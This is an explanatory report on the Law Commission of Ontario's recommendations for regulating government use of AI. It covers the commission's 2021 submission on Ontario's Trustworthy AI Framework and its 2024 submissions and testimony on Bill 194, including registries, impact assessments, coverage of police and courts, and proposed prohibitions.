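# Nye Thomas and the Law Commission of Ontario on public-sector AI law, from the Trustworthy AI Framework to Bill 194

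## Who is Nye Thomas, and what did the Law Commission of Ontario advise in 2021?

Nye Thomas is the executive director of the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), an independent law reform body at York University's Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. The LCO studies areas of law that may need changing and publishes recommendations, which the government of Ontario, Canada's most populous province, is free to ignore. The Law Foundation of Ontario, the Law Society of Ontario, Osgoode Hall and York University fund it. Its projects have covered topics including class actions, defamation and small estates. Since 2020 it has also published a series of papers on artificial intelligence (AI) in government, which Thomas has helped write and for which he has been the public spokesperson.

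The papers concern software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Governments in several countries use it to decide who qualifies for a benefit, to flag families for child welfare investigators and to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date. The LCO's first paper, *The Rise and Fall of Algorithms in the American Justice System* (October 2020), covered the tools American courts use in bail and sentencing. Reformers had welcomed these tools as a remedy for racist decision-making, but within a few years critics were faulting them for racial bias, poor data and secrecy. *Legal Issues and Government AI Development* (March 2021) summarised workshops the LCO ran with the Ontario Digital Service, a provincial government office.

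In *Regulating AI*, Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay (2021) found one significant Canadian instrument, the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and nothing equivalent in Ontario or any other province. That left police services, school boards, hospitals, child welfare agencies and municipalities without any dedicated rules. Police services covering most of Ontario's population were already using facial recognition. Nobody could say how much else was in use, because no central list existed. Ontario's public data catalogue described eight tools in March 2021, including a COVID-19 questionnaire for people entering courthouses, but disclosure was not mandatory across the government.

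Thomas conceded in an interview for Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap* (2021) that in Canada "these technologies haven't been developed extensively". He thought Ontario could use other countries' experience, good and bad, to write its rules before it had failures of its own.

### Guidelines, directives and law

Much of the LCO's advice concerns what kind of rule Ontario should write. A statute is a law that the legislature debates and passes. A regulation is a binding rule that cabinet or a minister makes under a statute, without a vote in the legislature. Thomas and colleagues use "regulation" more loosely, for everything from statutes to best practices. An ethical guideline describes good conduct, but compliance is voluntary. If an official disregards one, there is typically no penalty and no remedy for the person affected.

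The federal Directive rests on the Financial Administration Act, and most federal departments must follow it. But both the duty to comply and the sanctions are internal to government, as the law professor Teresa Scassa points out in a passage that Thomas and colleagues quote. The Directive gives people no right to sue when a department breaches it in dealing with them.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. The version that the Government of Canada published in 2021 applies to systems that departments developed or procured after 1 April 2020. The directive covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests.

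Before such a system goes into production, the senior official in charge of the programme completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of about 60 questions. Some concern the effects on people, such as whether those affected are particularly vulnerable, whether the impact can be reversed and how long it will last. Others concern the software, such as whether the algorithm is a trade secret or hard to explain, and the safeguards, such as whether a human can override the result. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, which determine what the department must do. At least one expert must review a Level II system, and at least two must review a Level IV system. At Levels III and IV, the department must publish a plain-language account of how the system works and what data trained it. Requirements for notice, explanation, staff training and human intervention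 also vary with the level. The department's duties at every level include testing for unintended bias and telling people how they can challenge a decision. It must also publish the results of the assessment.

Thomas and colleagues thought the Directive was a good framework to build on, but they listed its gaps. It exempts national security systems. Its focus on administrative decisions appears to leave out predictive policing, police facial recognition and the risk scores that courts use in bail hearings. Its expert reviewers may be government employees. It also promises people "applicable recourse options" without creating a legal right to any remedy.

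On 21 April 2021, one week after *Regulating AI*, the European Commission published a different model, the draft of the EU's AI Act. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) sets rules according to a system's tier of risk. It would ban certain harmful practices. Before high-risk systems reached the market, they would have to meet mandatory requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and pass a conformity assessment. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main duty would be to tell people that they were dealing with a machine. Makers of low-risk systems could follow the high-risk rules voluntarily, as the Library of Congress noted in *European Union* (2021).

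### Ontario's consultation and the ten recommendations

Ontario held its own consultation from 7 May to 4 June 2021. The Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021) outlined a Trustworthy AI Framework for the province's use of AI, with three commitments. Under "No AI in secret", people would know when government used algorithms to process their applications and could contest errors. "AI use Ontarians can trust" meant rules in proportion to risk. "AI that serves all Ontarians" meant that government AI would uphold individual rights and not reinforce existing discrimination. The plan was modest in its legal form. The government wrote, "To start, we will create guidelines for the government's use of AI."

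The LCO replied in June. In the Law Commission of Ontario's *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021), it welcomed the three commitments and made ten recommendations for fulfilling them. The first six are public commitments that it wanted from the government:

1. to procure, operate or deploy no high-risk AI before adopting the framework;
2. to establish the framework in legislation and regulations, with provisions on bias and discrimination;
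3. to make AI registers and the disclosure of impact assessments mandatory;
4. to include criminal justice tools, such as facial recognition, predictive policing and bail or sentencing risk scores;
5. to cover all governments, agencies, courts and tribunals under provincial jurisdiction;
6. to keep seeking public input in every phase.

The other four are first steps:

7. to set up a multidisciplinary expert task force;
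8. to give priority to identifying prohibited and high-risk systems and developing an impact assessment tool;
9. to work with other Canadian governments on national standards;
10. to publish measures of the framework's performance.

The call for legislation went directly against the plan to start with guidelines. The LCO argued that guidelines are too vague and rely on voluntary compliance. In April, Thomas and colleagues had given the example of a guideline that states an AI system should be lawful without specifying which laws apply. A statute would put the same duties on all the bodies it covers, and only the legislature could change the basic rules.

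*Regulating AI* records the objections that detailed rules may discourage investment, that the technology may outpace them, and that it may be too soon to codify anything. Thomas and colleagues responded with what they called a mixed model, in which a statute sets out the basic rules while directives, standards and best practices supply the detail. They also argued that the American experience with risk scores refutes the idea that guidelines are enough. That experience shows what can happen when tools are adopted before general rules exist, but it is much weaker evidence that a statute works better than a well-enforced directive, which hardly anyone could have known in 2021. As Thomas and colleagues acknowledged, the federal Directive had been in full effect for about a year, and there was little practical experience to draw on. The legislative model they preferred, Washington State's House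 Bill 1655, was only a proposal. The better argument for legislation is the principle that when a government system can take away someone's benefits or liberty, elected members should make the rules, and those rules should give that person rights they can enforce.

An AI register is a public website that lists the systems a government uses. Without one, a person may never learn that software played a part in a decision, and so cannot contest it. The LCO tied disclosure to procedural fairness, the legal duty of public bodies to give people notice, a hearing and reasons. It also saw disclosure as a chance to catch discriminatory results, software errors and bad data. Publishing a system's risk assessment provides a check on its accuracy. Under the federal model, the official responsible for a system fills in the questionnaire that determines how strictly the rules apply to it, and Thomas and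 colleagues warned that governments might understate the risk, deliberately or not. Many officials worried that disclosure would help people game a system, and were wary of releasing source code. The LCO nonetheless wanted broad disclosure of data. It recommended starting from the federal questionnaire and changing it. For example, *Regulating AI* proposed adding an explicit assurance that the system complies with human rights law and with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution.

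On coverage, the LCO reasoned that the most dangerous uses fall outside the federal Directive. Criminal justice tools can affect a person's liberty, and the LCO feared that they would worsen the over-representation of low-income, Indigenous and racialized people in Ontario's courts and jails. It also pointed to other jurisdictions where municipalities, police services and child welfare agencies had deployed some of the riskiest systems. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021) describes an Ontario case that a framework binding only provincial ministries would not have covered. According to a 2020 review for the education minister, the Peel District School Board had vetted prospective teachers with an algorithm that favoured candidates resembling earlier successful hires and appeared to screen out qualified racialized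 applicants.

The expert task force was to advise on turning all this into law. The LCO justified it by the complexity of the subject and the number of disciplines involved. Those are reasonable grounds, but the LCO's own research described problems with a similar task force in New York City. Its members could not agree on a definition of the automated decision systems they were meant to study, or even on whether the definition should be broad or narrow. Community advocates then attacked its report for the lack of public input. The LCO concluded that consultation needs public education first, but did not explain how an Ontario task force would avoid the deadlock over definitions.

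### The pause on high-risk systems

The pause would have constrained the government sooner than any of the other nine recommendations. The LCO argued that a framework would lose its credibility and purpose if the province put high-risk systems into service while still writing it. The recommendation covers operating a system as well as buying one, so it would also apply to existing systems. The LCO opposed any "grandfathering", whereas the federal Directive applies only to systems from after April 2020.

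The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) relied on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III of the European proposal to define "high-risk", and reprinted the annex as an appendix. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The LCO added child welfare, housing decisions and fraud detection in a footnote. It conceded in another footnote that some entries, such as those on credit scores and migration, would not apply to a province.

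Annex III, however, is a list of "High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)", which may go on the market once they meet the requirements. The bans are in Article 5, which the LCO did not cite. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Consultation Submission regarding Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2021) quotes them at length. Article 5 would prohibit AI that distorts people's behaviour in ways likely to harm them, either through subliminal techniques or by exploiting a group's age or disability. It would also prohibit social scoring by public authorities, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. And it would stop police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for finding victims such as missing children, preventing an imminent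 threat to life or a terrorist attack, and tracing certain suspects.

The LCO confused the lists of prohibited and high-risk systems more than once. It described Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III as an emerging international standard "of prohibited and high-risk AI systems", though they cover only high-risk ones. Later it wrote that the European rules prohibit most "real time" uses of facial recognition and biometric identification, but cited section 1 of Annex III, which lists the technology as high-risk. The actual ban is also narrower than the LCO suggested, because it applies only to law enforcement in public places and has exceptions.

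A ministry that followed the LCO's list exactly would shelve a tool for assessing students, which Annex III names, but would find no mention of social scoring. Probably nobody read that omission as permission, since the LCO said that its list was not exhaustive and recommendation 8 asked for work on identifying prohibited systems. Still, "prohibited" covers both systems banned until the law exists and systems banned permanently. The government received a detailed list for the temporary ban but, for the permanent one, little beyond support for restricting real-time facial recognition.

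As a temporary measure, the borrowing makes more sense than the citations do. The European proposal would allow a high-risk system only after it had met the requirements. Ontario had no requirements yet, so pausing high-risk systems until it did follows the same logic. The LCO did not examine the drawbacks of its pause, which had no end date and depended on the legislature. Ontario introduced Bill 194, its bill on public-sector AI, only in May 2024. The LCO also did not discuss an obvious middle course, which was to let ministries use high-risk systems in the meantime if they completed and published the federal assessment. The list is also hard to reconcile with *Regulating AI*, where Thomas and colleagues had rejected a simple division into high and low risk and preferred the Directive's four levels. Annex III gives software that helps prioritize ambulance calls the same status as software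 that predicts reoffending.

### What other bodies asked for

Other participants in the consultation included the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), which promotes and enforces the province's Human Rights Code; the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, a national non-governmental organisation; and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), the independent officer who oversees the province's privacy and access-to-information laws. Like the LCO, all three wanted the public to see impact assessments. The civil liberties association wanted the law to require a published assessment before an AI system could be used, and the OHRC wanted an independent body to ensure that assessments and audits continued. *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) was milder, encouraging publication "wherever feasible", or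 at least summaries. The agreement carries slightly less weight than four independent opinions would, because the OHRC said that the LCO's work had informed its recommendations and the IPC cited *Regulating AI*.

These organizations differed on which uses of AI should be prohibited, and for how long. The Ontario Human Rights Commission agreed with the LCO that the framework belonged in legislation and should cover municipalities and police, but until the law existed it asked only that the government act "with caution". The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario distinguished the European bans from the high-risk category, and suggested that Ontario consider wider grounds for prohibiting uses of AI, "at least temporarily". Its example was California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, which had a fixed term of three years, unlike the LCO's pause. The Canadian Civil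 Liberties Association asked for prohibitions with no expiry on AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerable groups, and on police use of facial recognition for mass surveillance.

When the Government of Ontario reported what it had heard, it introduced the results on "No AI in secret" with a passage on why disclosure matters, copied word for word from the LCO's submission without naming the LCO. For the next commitment, it quoted the OHRC in a sentence that presupposes legislation. The open-government plan that followed, in the Government of Ontario's *Summary*, committed the province to consulting the public on putting its existing AI guidance into practice and to refining its inventory of algorithms through user research. The province also said it would keep developing the framework by building a risk-based assessment tool.

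## Why did the commission want binding rules in Bill 194 itself, and whom should they cover?

Todd McCarthy, Ontario's Minister of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, introduced Bill 194 on 13 May 2024. The bill would amend the province's privacy legislation and create a new statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA), covering cyber security, children's data and AI. The AI provisions ran to three sections, about a page and a half. The LCO sent a submission to the government in June and a second one to the legislature's Standing Committee on Justice Policy in November. Thomas and his colleague Susie Lindsay also testified before the committee. The LCO had argued in 2021 for legislation instead of guidelines, and the argument was now over how much the government could leave out of the bill and fill in later.

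### How the AI provisions worked

The Law Commission of Ontario's June submission, *Bill 194* (2024), goes through the bill clause by clause. Section 5(1) applied only to "such public sector entities as may be prescribed", and only when they used AI "in prescribed circumstances". "Prescribed" means named in a regulation, so a hospital could fall outside section 5 if no regulation named hospitals, or if a regulation named them but not for the kind of AI use in question.

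The main duties of a body covered by the bill were to inform the public about its use of AI, develop and implement an "accountability framework", and manage the risks. What each duty required also depended on regulations. For example, the body had to give the public information "in accordance with the regulations" and take "such steps as may be prescribed" to manage risk. Further subsections allowed the province to prohibit or restrict uses of AI by regulation.

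Suppose the legislature had passed this text and the government had then made no regulations. A children's aid society buys software that scores families for the risk of neglect. The society is a "public sector entity" under the definition in section 1, but no regulation prescribes it, so section 5 does not apply. Now suppose the government prescribes children's aid societies and this use of AI, but makes no other regulation. The society must have an accountability framework, but can put almost anything in it. The society has a duty that an outsider could check only once a further regulation sets out what the framework must contain.

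At the hearing on 14 November, McCarthy, for the government, openly described the bill as "setting the stage for potential future regulation of AI" (Ontario Legislature, 2024). Chris Glover, an opposition member, had counted 52 uses of the word "regulation" in the bill and one of "transparency".

### Statute or regulation

As in 2021, the LCO wanted basic duties that only the legislature could change, after a debate the public could follow. It also saw "no assurance that regulations will address these subjects", meaning human rights, risk categories, impact assessments and the other gaps it had listed. In July, Ryan Fritsch, a lawyer at the LCO, objected more bluntly that regulations "can be developed and approved in Cabinet without direct legislative oversight" (Burns, 2024, *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says*). Thomas was more conciliatory in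 the same article, citing "extraordinary goodwill" among groups that wanted to get the rules right. He thought Ontario could still avoid the secrecy that had caused trouble elsewhere. A ministry spokesman replied that the province would review all the feedback.

McCarthy answered that the technology moves too quickly for statutes and that the government had to be "nimble and agile". He promised to consult experts and the privacy commissioner, and to publish proposed regulations on the province's online registry. As minister, he would remain accountable to the legislature. Will Bouma, a government member, said the government had introduced the bill in the spring and it was now November, and asked whether every tweak should take that long. His colleague Aris Babikian argued that nobody could foresee how AI would develop, so suggestions like the LCO's belonged in regulations.

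The LCO had the better case on public participation, though by less than it implied. A minister's promise to consult does not bind the next minister. Patricia Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner, agreed that making a statute is generally more transparent than making a regulation, but she also thought the province could open up the regulation-making process. The legislative process for Bill 194 also moved quickly. The committee held two days of hearings. Written submissions closed at 6 p.m. on the day Thomas testified, a Friday, and amendments were due the following Tuesday.

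Charles Finlay, head of the Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, made the clearest case for flexibility. He appeared alongside Thomas on 15 November, mainly to discuss the bill's cyber security sections (Ontario Legislature, 2024). He listed attacks on hospitals, school boards and municipalities, and argued that rules must change as fast as the attackers do. When asked whether AI principles should go into the statute, he answered "potentially, yes". But when Glover asked about writing AI risk categories into it, he said he would be concerned about losing flexibility.

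Finlay's argument works well for cyber security, where adversaries study the defences and adapt, but it applies poorly to most of what the LCO wanted. A duty to tell someone that software helped to refuse her benefits would still be relevant after the software became outdated. Thomas made a similar point when a government member asked what safeguards could help children. He cited "law lag", the tendency of law to trail behind technology, and said the answer was to regulate organizations rather than code. He compared this to public spending, where governments do not approve every purchase but already hold every agency to common rules. Kosseim similarly wanted principles and agreed prohibitions in the statute, with details that might need updating left to regulations.

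Government members pressed Thomas on whether Ontario should simply get started. He agreed in principle that a province should start somewhere and learn from experience, but said the bill "just isn't quite at the starting line yet". He told them that the EU's AI Act was 140 pages and the American executive orders on federal AI were 60, with hundreds or thousands more pages supporting them, while Bill 194 had about a page and a half on AI. He said a law as long as the EU's would be overreach. When Stéphane Sarrazin, a government member, asked whether the LCO still agreed that "we need to move on this", Thomas said yes. Lindsay had just said that the LCO would support the bill if the committee accepted all the LCO's amendments.

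The page counts were effective in testimony but are a crude measure, because much of the EU Act concerns companies that sell AI systems, and Bill 194 did not try to regulate those companies. A more useful measure is what public bodies would have had to do on the day the law took effect, and the bill as introduced would have required nothing of them then.

The Law Commission of Ontario's November submission, *Bill 194* (2024), supplied replacement text for section 5 that would have put some binding rules in the statute itself, but fewer than the LCO's rhetoric suggested. Under the one duty it spelled out, a public body would have to notify people when an AI system made or aided a decision about them. The stricter duties depended on risk categories that "shall be prescribed in regulations". The word "shall" would have required the government to act, where the original text only permitted it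 to. But the LCO proposed no deadline, so a slow government could still have left the stricter duties without content.

The two sides therefore disagreed less than they suggested. The LCO accepted regulations for the details, and hardly anyone at the hearings objected to putting principles in the statute. Glover repeatedly asked witnesses whether the bill should require AI to be reliable, safe, transparent, accountable and respectful of privacy and human rights. The Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research body, and two technology industry associations said yes. André Côté of the Dais, a think tank, also agreed but wanted "principles-plus", warning that AI policy has had plenty of principles and too few specific, enforceable provisions.

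Côté also raised a problem with how binding the rules would be. Under section 13 of the new Act, a failure to comply would not affect the validity of a decision. Even if a person showed that a ministry had broken the Act's AI rules, the Act would give her no ground for overturning the ministry's decision about her. In 2021 the LCO had criticised the federal Directive because it created no legal right to a remedy, and its June submission noted that Bill 194 specified no remedies either. Yet none of the wording the LCO proposed in November would have changed section 13. The amendments would have told people that they had a right to contest a decision, but would not have created that right.

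### Whether existing rights law was enough

The bill's preamble stated that public-sector AI should be responsible, transparent, accountable and secure, and should protect privacy. It did not mention human rights or procedural fairness. In June the LCO proposed adding both, and in November it also wanted "should" changed to "must".

The obvious objection is that public bodies already have to respect human rights. Brian Saunderson, a government member, pointed out that Ontario's Human Rights Code takes precedence over other provincial statutes, so Bill 194 would be subject to it whatever the preamble contained. Finlay thought the Code and the Charter of Rights and Freedoms were sufficient safeguards. McCarthy replied that "the bill speaks for itself" when he was asked twice whether he would add a statement on human rights.

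Patricia DeGuire, chief commissioner of the OHRC, told Saunderson that courts would assume the legislature had not intended anything it left out of a statute. This is a weak legal argument, because the Code applies whether or not another statute repeats it, and she said herself that all legislation must comply with it. She had a better argument in Ontario's policing statute, whose principles mention the importance of both the Charter and the Code. The police would be bound by both without that passage, so the legislature evidently thought the reminder was worth including.

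In reply, Lindsay told the committee that human rights law is "an ex post assessment", meaning that someone brings a claim after things have gone wrong and a tribunal or court then looks back at what happened. She added that Pittsburgh, Wisconsin, Australia, Denmark and the Netherlands all had human rights frameworks much like Ontario's, and that governments there had still deployed discriminatory AI systems. The chair cut her off before she could describe any of them.

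The Dutch case, which DeGuire had outlined the day before, shows that Lindsay was right about timing. The Dutch tax authority, using an algorithmic system, wrongly investigated 20,000 families for childcare benefit fraud. Many of the families had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities. The debts it imposed drove families into poverty, and more than 1,000 children went into care. The Dutch constitution already forbade discrimination, and the European Convention on Human Rights already bound the country. The Dutch data protection authority did conclude that the tax authority had used nationality in a discriminatory way, but only in 2020, after the families had suffered the harm.

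The case offers much weaker support for the proposed preamble. Dutch officials already had a constitutional ban on discrimination and did not need another reminder that it was wrong. A check before the system went into use might have helped, if somebody had been required to explain why the system considered nationality. Even that would not have prevented all the harm, since some of the worst came from officials demanding whole allowances back over small errors, under a repayment rule that would have been harsh without an algorithm too.

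Lindsay herself described a preamble as "an interpretive guide". A preamble helps officials and courts read the rest of a statute but imposes no duties. The LCO's amendment to section 5(3), by contrast, would have required an impact assessment before deployment, covering privacy, human rights and procedural fairness. As a compromise, Saunderson suggested that the regulations incorporate the human rights assessment tool that the LCO and the OHRC had developed. DeGuire thought this would help, but still wanted the principles in the statute because they would outlast any particular tool.

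The June submission also explains why rating a system's risk cannot replace a human rights check. A risk rating can lead an agency to weigh people's rights against its own efficiency, whereas human rights law gives those rights priority with rare exceptions. Even a system that nobody would class as high-risk can discriminate.

Much the same reasoning applies to procedural fairness, which Ontario's public bodies already owe people. But a claimant who doesn't know about a score cannot respond to it, and the software may not supply the reasons an official needs to give. The LCO wanted public bodies to deal with these problems while designing a system, because a court that finds a decision unfair years later can do little for the people who never sued.

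### Police, courts and tribunals

Thomas told the committee that criminal justice was an important gap because its tools were the riskiest in the public sector, as the LCO had argued in 2021. Fritsch had said in July that he was not too worried about AI in a spell checker but very worried about AI deciding who gets bail. He doubted that judges could fill the gap case by case, because criminal cases can narrow to a set of technical facts, and he wanted a more comprehensive approach.

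The LCO's explanation of the gap, however, contains a mistake. Section 1 of the bill defined a "public sector entity" as a children's aid society, a school board, or an "institution" under Ontario's provincial or municipal freedom-of-information statute. In both submissions, the LCO states that neither statute's definition of "institution" includes police services, courts or tribunals, and concludes that the bill could not cover them.

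This claim is wrong about the police. The municipal statute lists police service boards by name, and that definition already governs requests for a local force's records. The provincial statute covers the Ontario Provincial Police because it covers every ministry, and the force belongs to the Ministry of the Solicitor General. The claim is also wrong about many tribunals, since the provincial statute covers bodies that the government designates by regulation, including the Landlord and Tenant Board. It is right about the courts, which neither definition includes.

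So the government could have applied the AI rules to the police without amending the bill, by prescribing the police by regulation. Section 5(1) and the government's plans kept them out. McCarthy told the committee that the first phase would focus on school boards, hospitals and children's aid societies. Thomas was right that police AI would go unregulated under the bill as it stood, but until the government made regulations, the same was true of every other public body's AI.

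Because of this mistake, the LCO asked in June only for a wider definition in section 1, adding police services and "courts, tribunals, and adjudicative agencies". That would have changed almost nothing for the police, because applying the rules to them would still have required a regulation. The November text fixed this by rewriting section 5(1) to apply "to all public sector entities if they use or intend to use" an AI system. It also kept the wider definition, with separate entries for police and for courts and tribunals. DeGuire instead asked the government to add policing and social assistance to the areas it would regulate first. This was a more modest request, and the bill as drafted already allowed it for the police and for provincial and municipal social services.

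Covering everyone at once would burden small municipalities. David Arbuckle, who heads an association of municipal managers, clerks and treasurers, testified that more than 60 per cent of Ontario's municipalities have fewer than 10,000 people, and some have as few as five staff. He asked for minimum standards or a sliding scale. The LCO proposed a sliding scale, and Lindsay told the committee that AI that worries nobody needs no rules. But the November text would have required every public body to list every AI system in a provincial registry. Read literally, that would include a township's spell checker if it met the bill's definition of AI. The LCO did not draft an exemption for trivial uses, which would have solved the problem.

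Courts pose a different difficulty because judges have to be independent of the government, which is a party to many of the cases they hear. The LCO's section 5(3) would have required every covered body to adopt an accountability framework that the province had developed. Rules that the courts wrote or helped write would be easier to defend than a framework from a minister's office.

### Existing systems and the two-year review

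The LCO repeated its 2021 demand for a pause on high-risk AI until the rules were in place, with no exemption for existing systems. In its June submission, it argued that "risk is risk", whether a system went into service before or after the law took effect. The principle is sound, because an exemption would have protected the oldest systems, which nobody had assessed under the new rules, and rewarded agencies for buying quickly.

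The LCO's proposed amendments did not clearly cover existing systems. Lindsay explained that seven of the ten November recommendations were amendments to the bill and the other three were promises the province could make. The rule on existing systems was one of the promises, so it had no statutory wording. The LCO's new section 5 required public bodies to publish information, assess impacts and manage risks "prior to deployment". An agency that had been running a system for years could have argued that it was too late for these requirements to apply. A compliance deadline for existing systems would have closed this gap.

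The LCO also wanted a mandatory public review of the Act and its regulations within two years of their enactment. In June it did not say who should conduct the review. In November it assigned the review to a new AI Commissioner, an office that another of its proposed amendments would create, so the review depended on that amendment passing too. The LCO's model was the federal Directive, which had already been reviewed three times. The third review, completed in 2022, led the government to extend the Directive to its internal services and to require departments to release impact assessments before a system goes into production. These changes are a good argument for regular reviews, but they are also some evidence for McCarthy's side of the argument, because the Directive is not a statute and the federal government could make them without a vote in Parliament.

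## What did the commission want disclosed, prohibited and independently overseen?

The LCO set out most precisely what it wanted public bodies to do in the replacement text for section 5 that it filed on 15 November 2024. That text was firmer than the June submission in some places and weaker in others, and the LCO did not explain the changes.

### The registry and the notice

The Law Commission of Ontario's draft section 5(2) would have required a public body, before deploying any AI system, whatever its risk, to post "prescribed information" about the system on a provincial registry. The body would also have had to notify anyone "subject to a decision made or aided by that system" and tell them of their right to contest it. The riskier the system, the more the body would have had to disclose. This included explaining in plain language how the system's components work and how it supports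 "the administrative decision", describing the training data, and publishing any audits and the impact assessment. The body would have had to update all of this regularly, and whenever the use of the system changed materially.

The LCO copied most of the extra items from the federal Directive, which requires them at its top two impact levels. One borrowed phrase, about supporting an administrative decision, fits a benefits system but not a police camera that scans a crowd. The LCO had criticised the Directive for failing to cover tools like that camera.

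In June, the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) wanted every registry entry to include an impact assessment. In the November draft, publication depended on the system's risk category. That undercuts the LCO's reason for publishing assessments, which was to catch agencies that understate a system's risk. An agency that rated its system too low might never have to publish the assessment containing the mistake. Regulations could have fixed this by requiring publication at every risk level, but the draft did not make this mandatory.

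The draft clause also drops the right to a human decision. The June submission recommended giving people, "in appropriate circumstances", a right to opt out of the AI system and have a person decide. The November explanation still mentions this as a possibility. An opt-out is expensive because the agency must keep enough staff to decide cases by hand, so leaving it out probably made the amendment easier to accept. Without an opt-out, someone who distrusted the software could only contest the result afterwards.

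She might also have had little information about the decision. The federal Directive requires departments to give people a meaningful explanation of a decision that software helped make, and Ontario had promised the same in its draft principles for ethical AI. The LCO complained that Bill 194 did not require explanations, but the LCO's own notice clause did not require them either. "Explainability requirements" appear in the draft only in a list of risk measures, which does not specify who should receive the explanation.

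### What Ontario's own catalogue listed

The LCO's best evidence for a mandatory registry was that Ontario's voluntary one had not grown. When the LCO checked the province's data catalogue again on 10 June 2024, it found the same eight tools as in March 2021, and it called its earlier advice to make disclosure mandatory "prophetic".

The count was unchanged even though ministries had new AI to list. The Government of Ontario now gives 15 May 2024 as the launch date of its OPS Generative AI Assistant, which writes and summarises text for staff of the Ontario Public Service (OPS). The catalogue was therefore missing at least one working system when the LCO checked, although a delay of under four weeks is not damning. The old catalogue page, the Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still has eight entries. At least two of them, a soil-mapping tool and a phosphorus calculator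 for farms, are marked as under review and not available to the public.

Ontario has since started a second list. The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*, an internal cabinet directive in effect since 1 December 2024, requires ministries to help publish their uses of AI. The list, *AI use cases in the OPS*, was published on 1 December 2025. As of its 9 June 2026 update, it had three entries: the generative assistant, a program that finds and counts regulatory requirements in Ontario's laws, and a chatbot that answers policy questions for more than 10,000 social assistance staff. Only government staff use these tools.

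The two lists are based on different definitions of AI, so the drop from eight entries to three does not mean that Ontario discloses less. The Government of Ontario's *COVID-19 Self-Assessment Tool*, one of the original eight, was a decision tree that led people through a series of questions. The new list excludes systems that follow set rules. It also excludes systems not yet in service, which the LCO wanted registered before launch, and anything the government withholds for reasons such as security, law enforcement or commercial sensitivity. Provincial agencies must publish their own lists, but the directive does not apply to hospitals, school boards or municipalities.

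The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) names six key systems as of September 2025. Two of them were due for release in December 2025 but were not on the public list the following June. They are Microsoft's Copilot for Office programs and a chatbot that answers staff questions about driver and vehicle transactions. Their release may have been late, or they may be exempt from disclosure. The public cannot tell which, because the government does not publish a count of the systems it withholds.

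The new list also has no column for each tool's potential impacts on Ontarians, which the old catalogue was supposed to describe. It has columns for the launch date, the data used and the human role, but none for risk level or an assessment. It comes close to the basic registry entry the LCO wanted for every ministry system, but has almost none of the further detail the LCO wanted for risky ones.

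### Impact assessments and levels of risk

In June the LCO accepted that each public body would develop its own accountability framework, as the bill provided, and only added a list of required contents. In November it proposed that the province write a single framework for all public bodies. Before deploying a system, a body would have to state its purpose, its expected benefit and the statutory objective it served. The LCO took this idea from data protection law, where organisations may use data only for purposes they have defined. The requirement was meant to prevent "drift", such as a tool bought to speed up payments gradually being used to investigate people. The body would also describe how it would monitor performance, and would complete an impact assessment covering privacy, human rights and procedural fairness.

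For the human rights part, the LCO was still developing a Human Rights AI Impact Assessment with the OHRC in June, and the two had released it by November. The tool guides public and private organisations through questions about discrimination and suggests ways to reduce it. It addresses problems beyond biased training data, such as software that can mistake the effects of a disability for cheating. The LCO told the committee that it had attached the tool as Appendix B, but that appendix is an excerpt from the LCO's work on AI in criminal justice, so members who wanted to read the assessment had to find it on the LCO's website.

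In June, the LCO said that for such assessments to work, they must be mandatory, use consistent criteria and be made public in some form. It also said that agencies must update them and that the assessment team should include members of the community the system is likely to affect. The November submission omitted this list. Its draft made assessments mandatory but described the community's part only as "consultations".

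The LCO still rejected a simple division of risk into high and low. Susie Lindsay told the Ontario Legislature's committee that two categories were "a bit too blunt". Some people had suggested five to her, and she called the EU's four another option. Her objection is sound, because with two levels a system just under the line escapes nearly all the duties, which gives an agency a strong incentive to argue that its system belongs there. But the draft only required regulations to prescribe "AI risk categories", so a government could have complied by prescribing two.

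The LCO also proposed ten areas that the province should consider treating as high-risk from the start. Most are specific, such as housing, child protection and tax, but one is "a government decision that impacts an individual", which covers nearly everything a government decides about people. If Ontario had adopted it, the sliding scale would have been pointless, because a reminder system for overdue library books might have faced the same rules as software that helps decide whether to remove a child from home.

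The draft has a similar problem with human rights. The LCO did not want agencies to trade these rights against efficiency and called them "immutable", which overstates the law. The Charter allows governments to limit rights when they can justify it, and the Human Rights Code allows an employer or public service to refuse an accommodation that would cause undue hardship, with cost as one factor. The LCO's concern is still valid, because the government has to justify the limit and cannot simply declare that the savings outweigh the harm. Every system therefore needs a human rights check, but the LCO's draft applied the framework's obligations "in accordance with risk categories", so a regulation could have excused low-risk systems from the check.

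### Prohibited uses

Both 2024 submissions name nine kinds of AI that Ontario should strongly consider banning:

- facial recognition and biometric identification for surveillance;
- collecting ("scraping") facial images to build recognition databases;
- predictive policing;
- systems that include misleading information;
- systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities;
- emotion recognition;
- social scoring;
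- behavioural tracking in certain contexts;
- analysis of behaviour on social networks.

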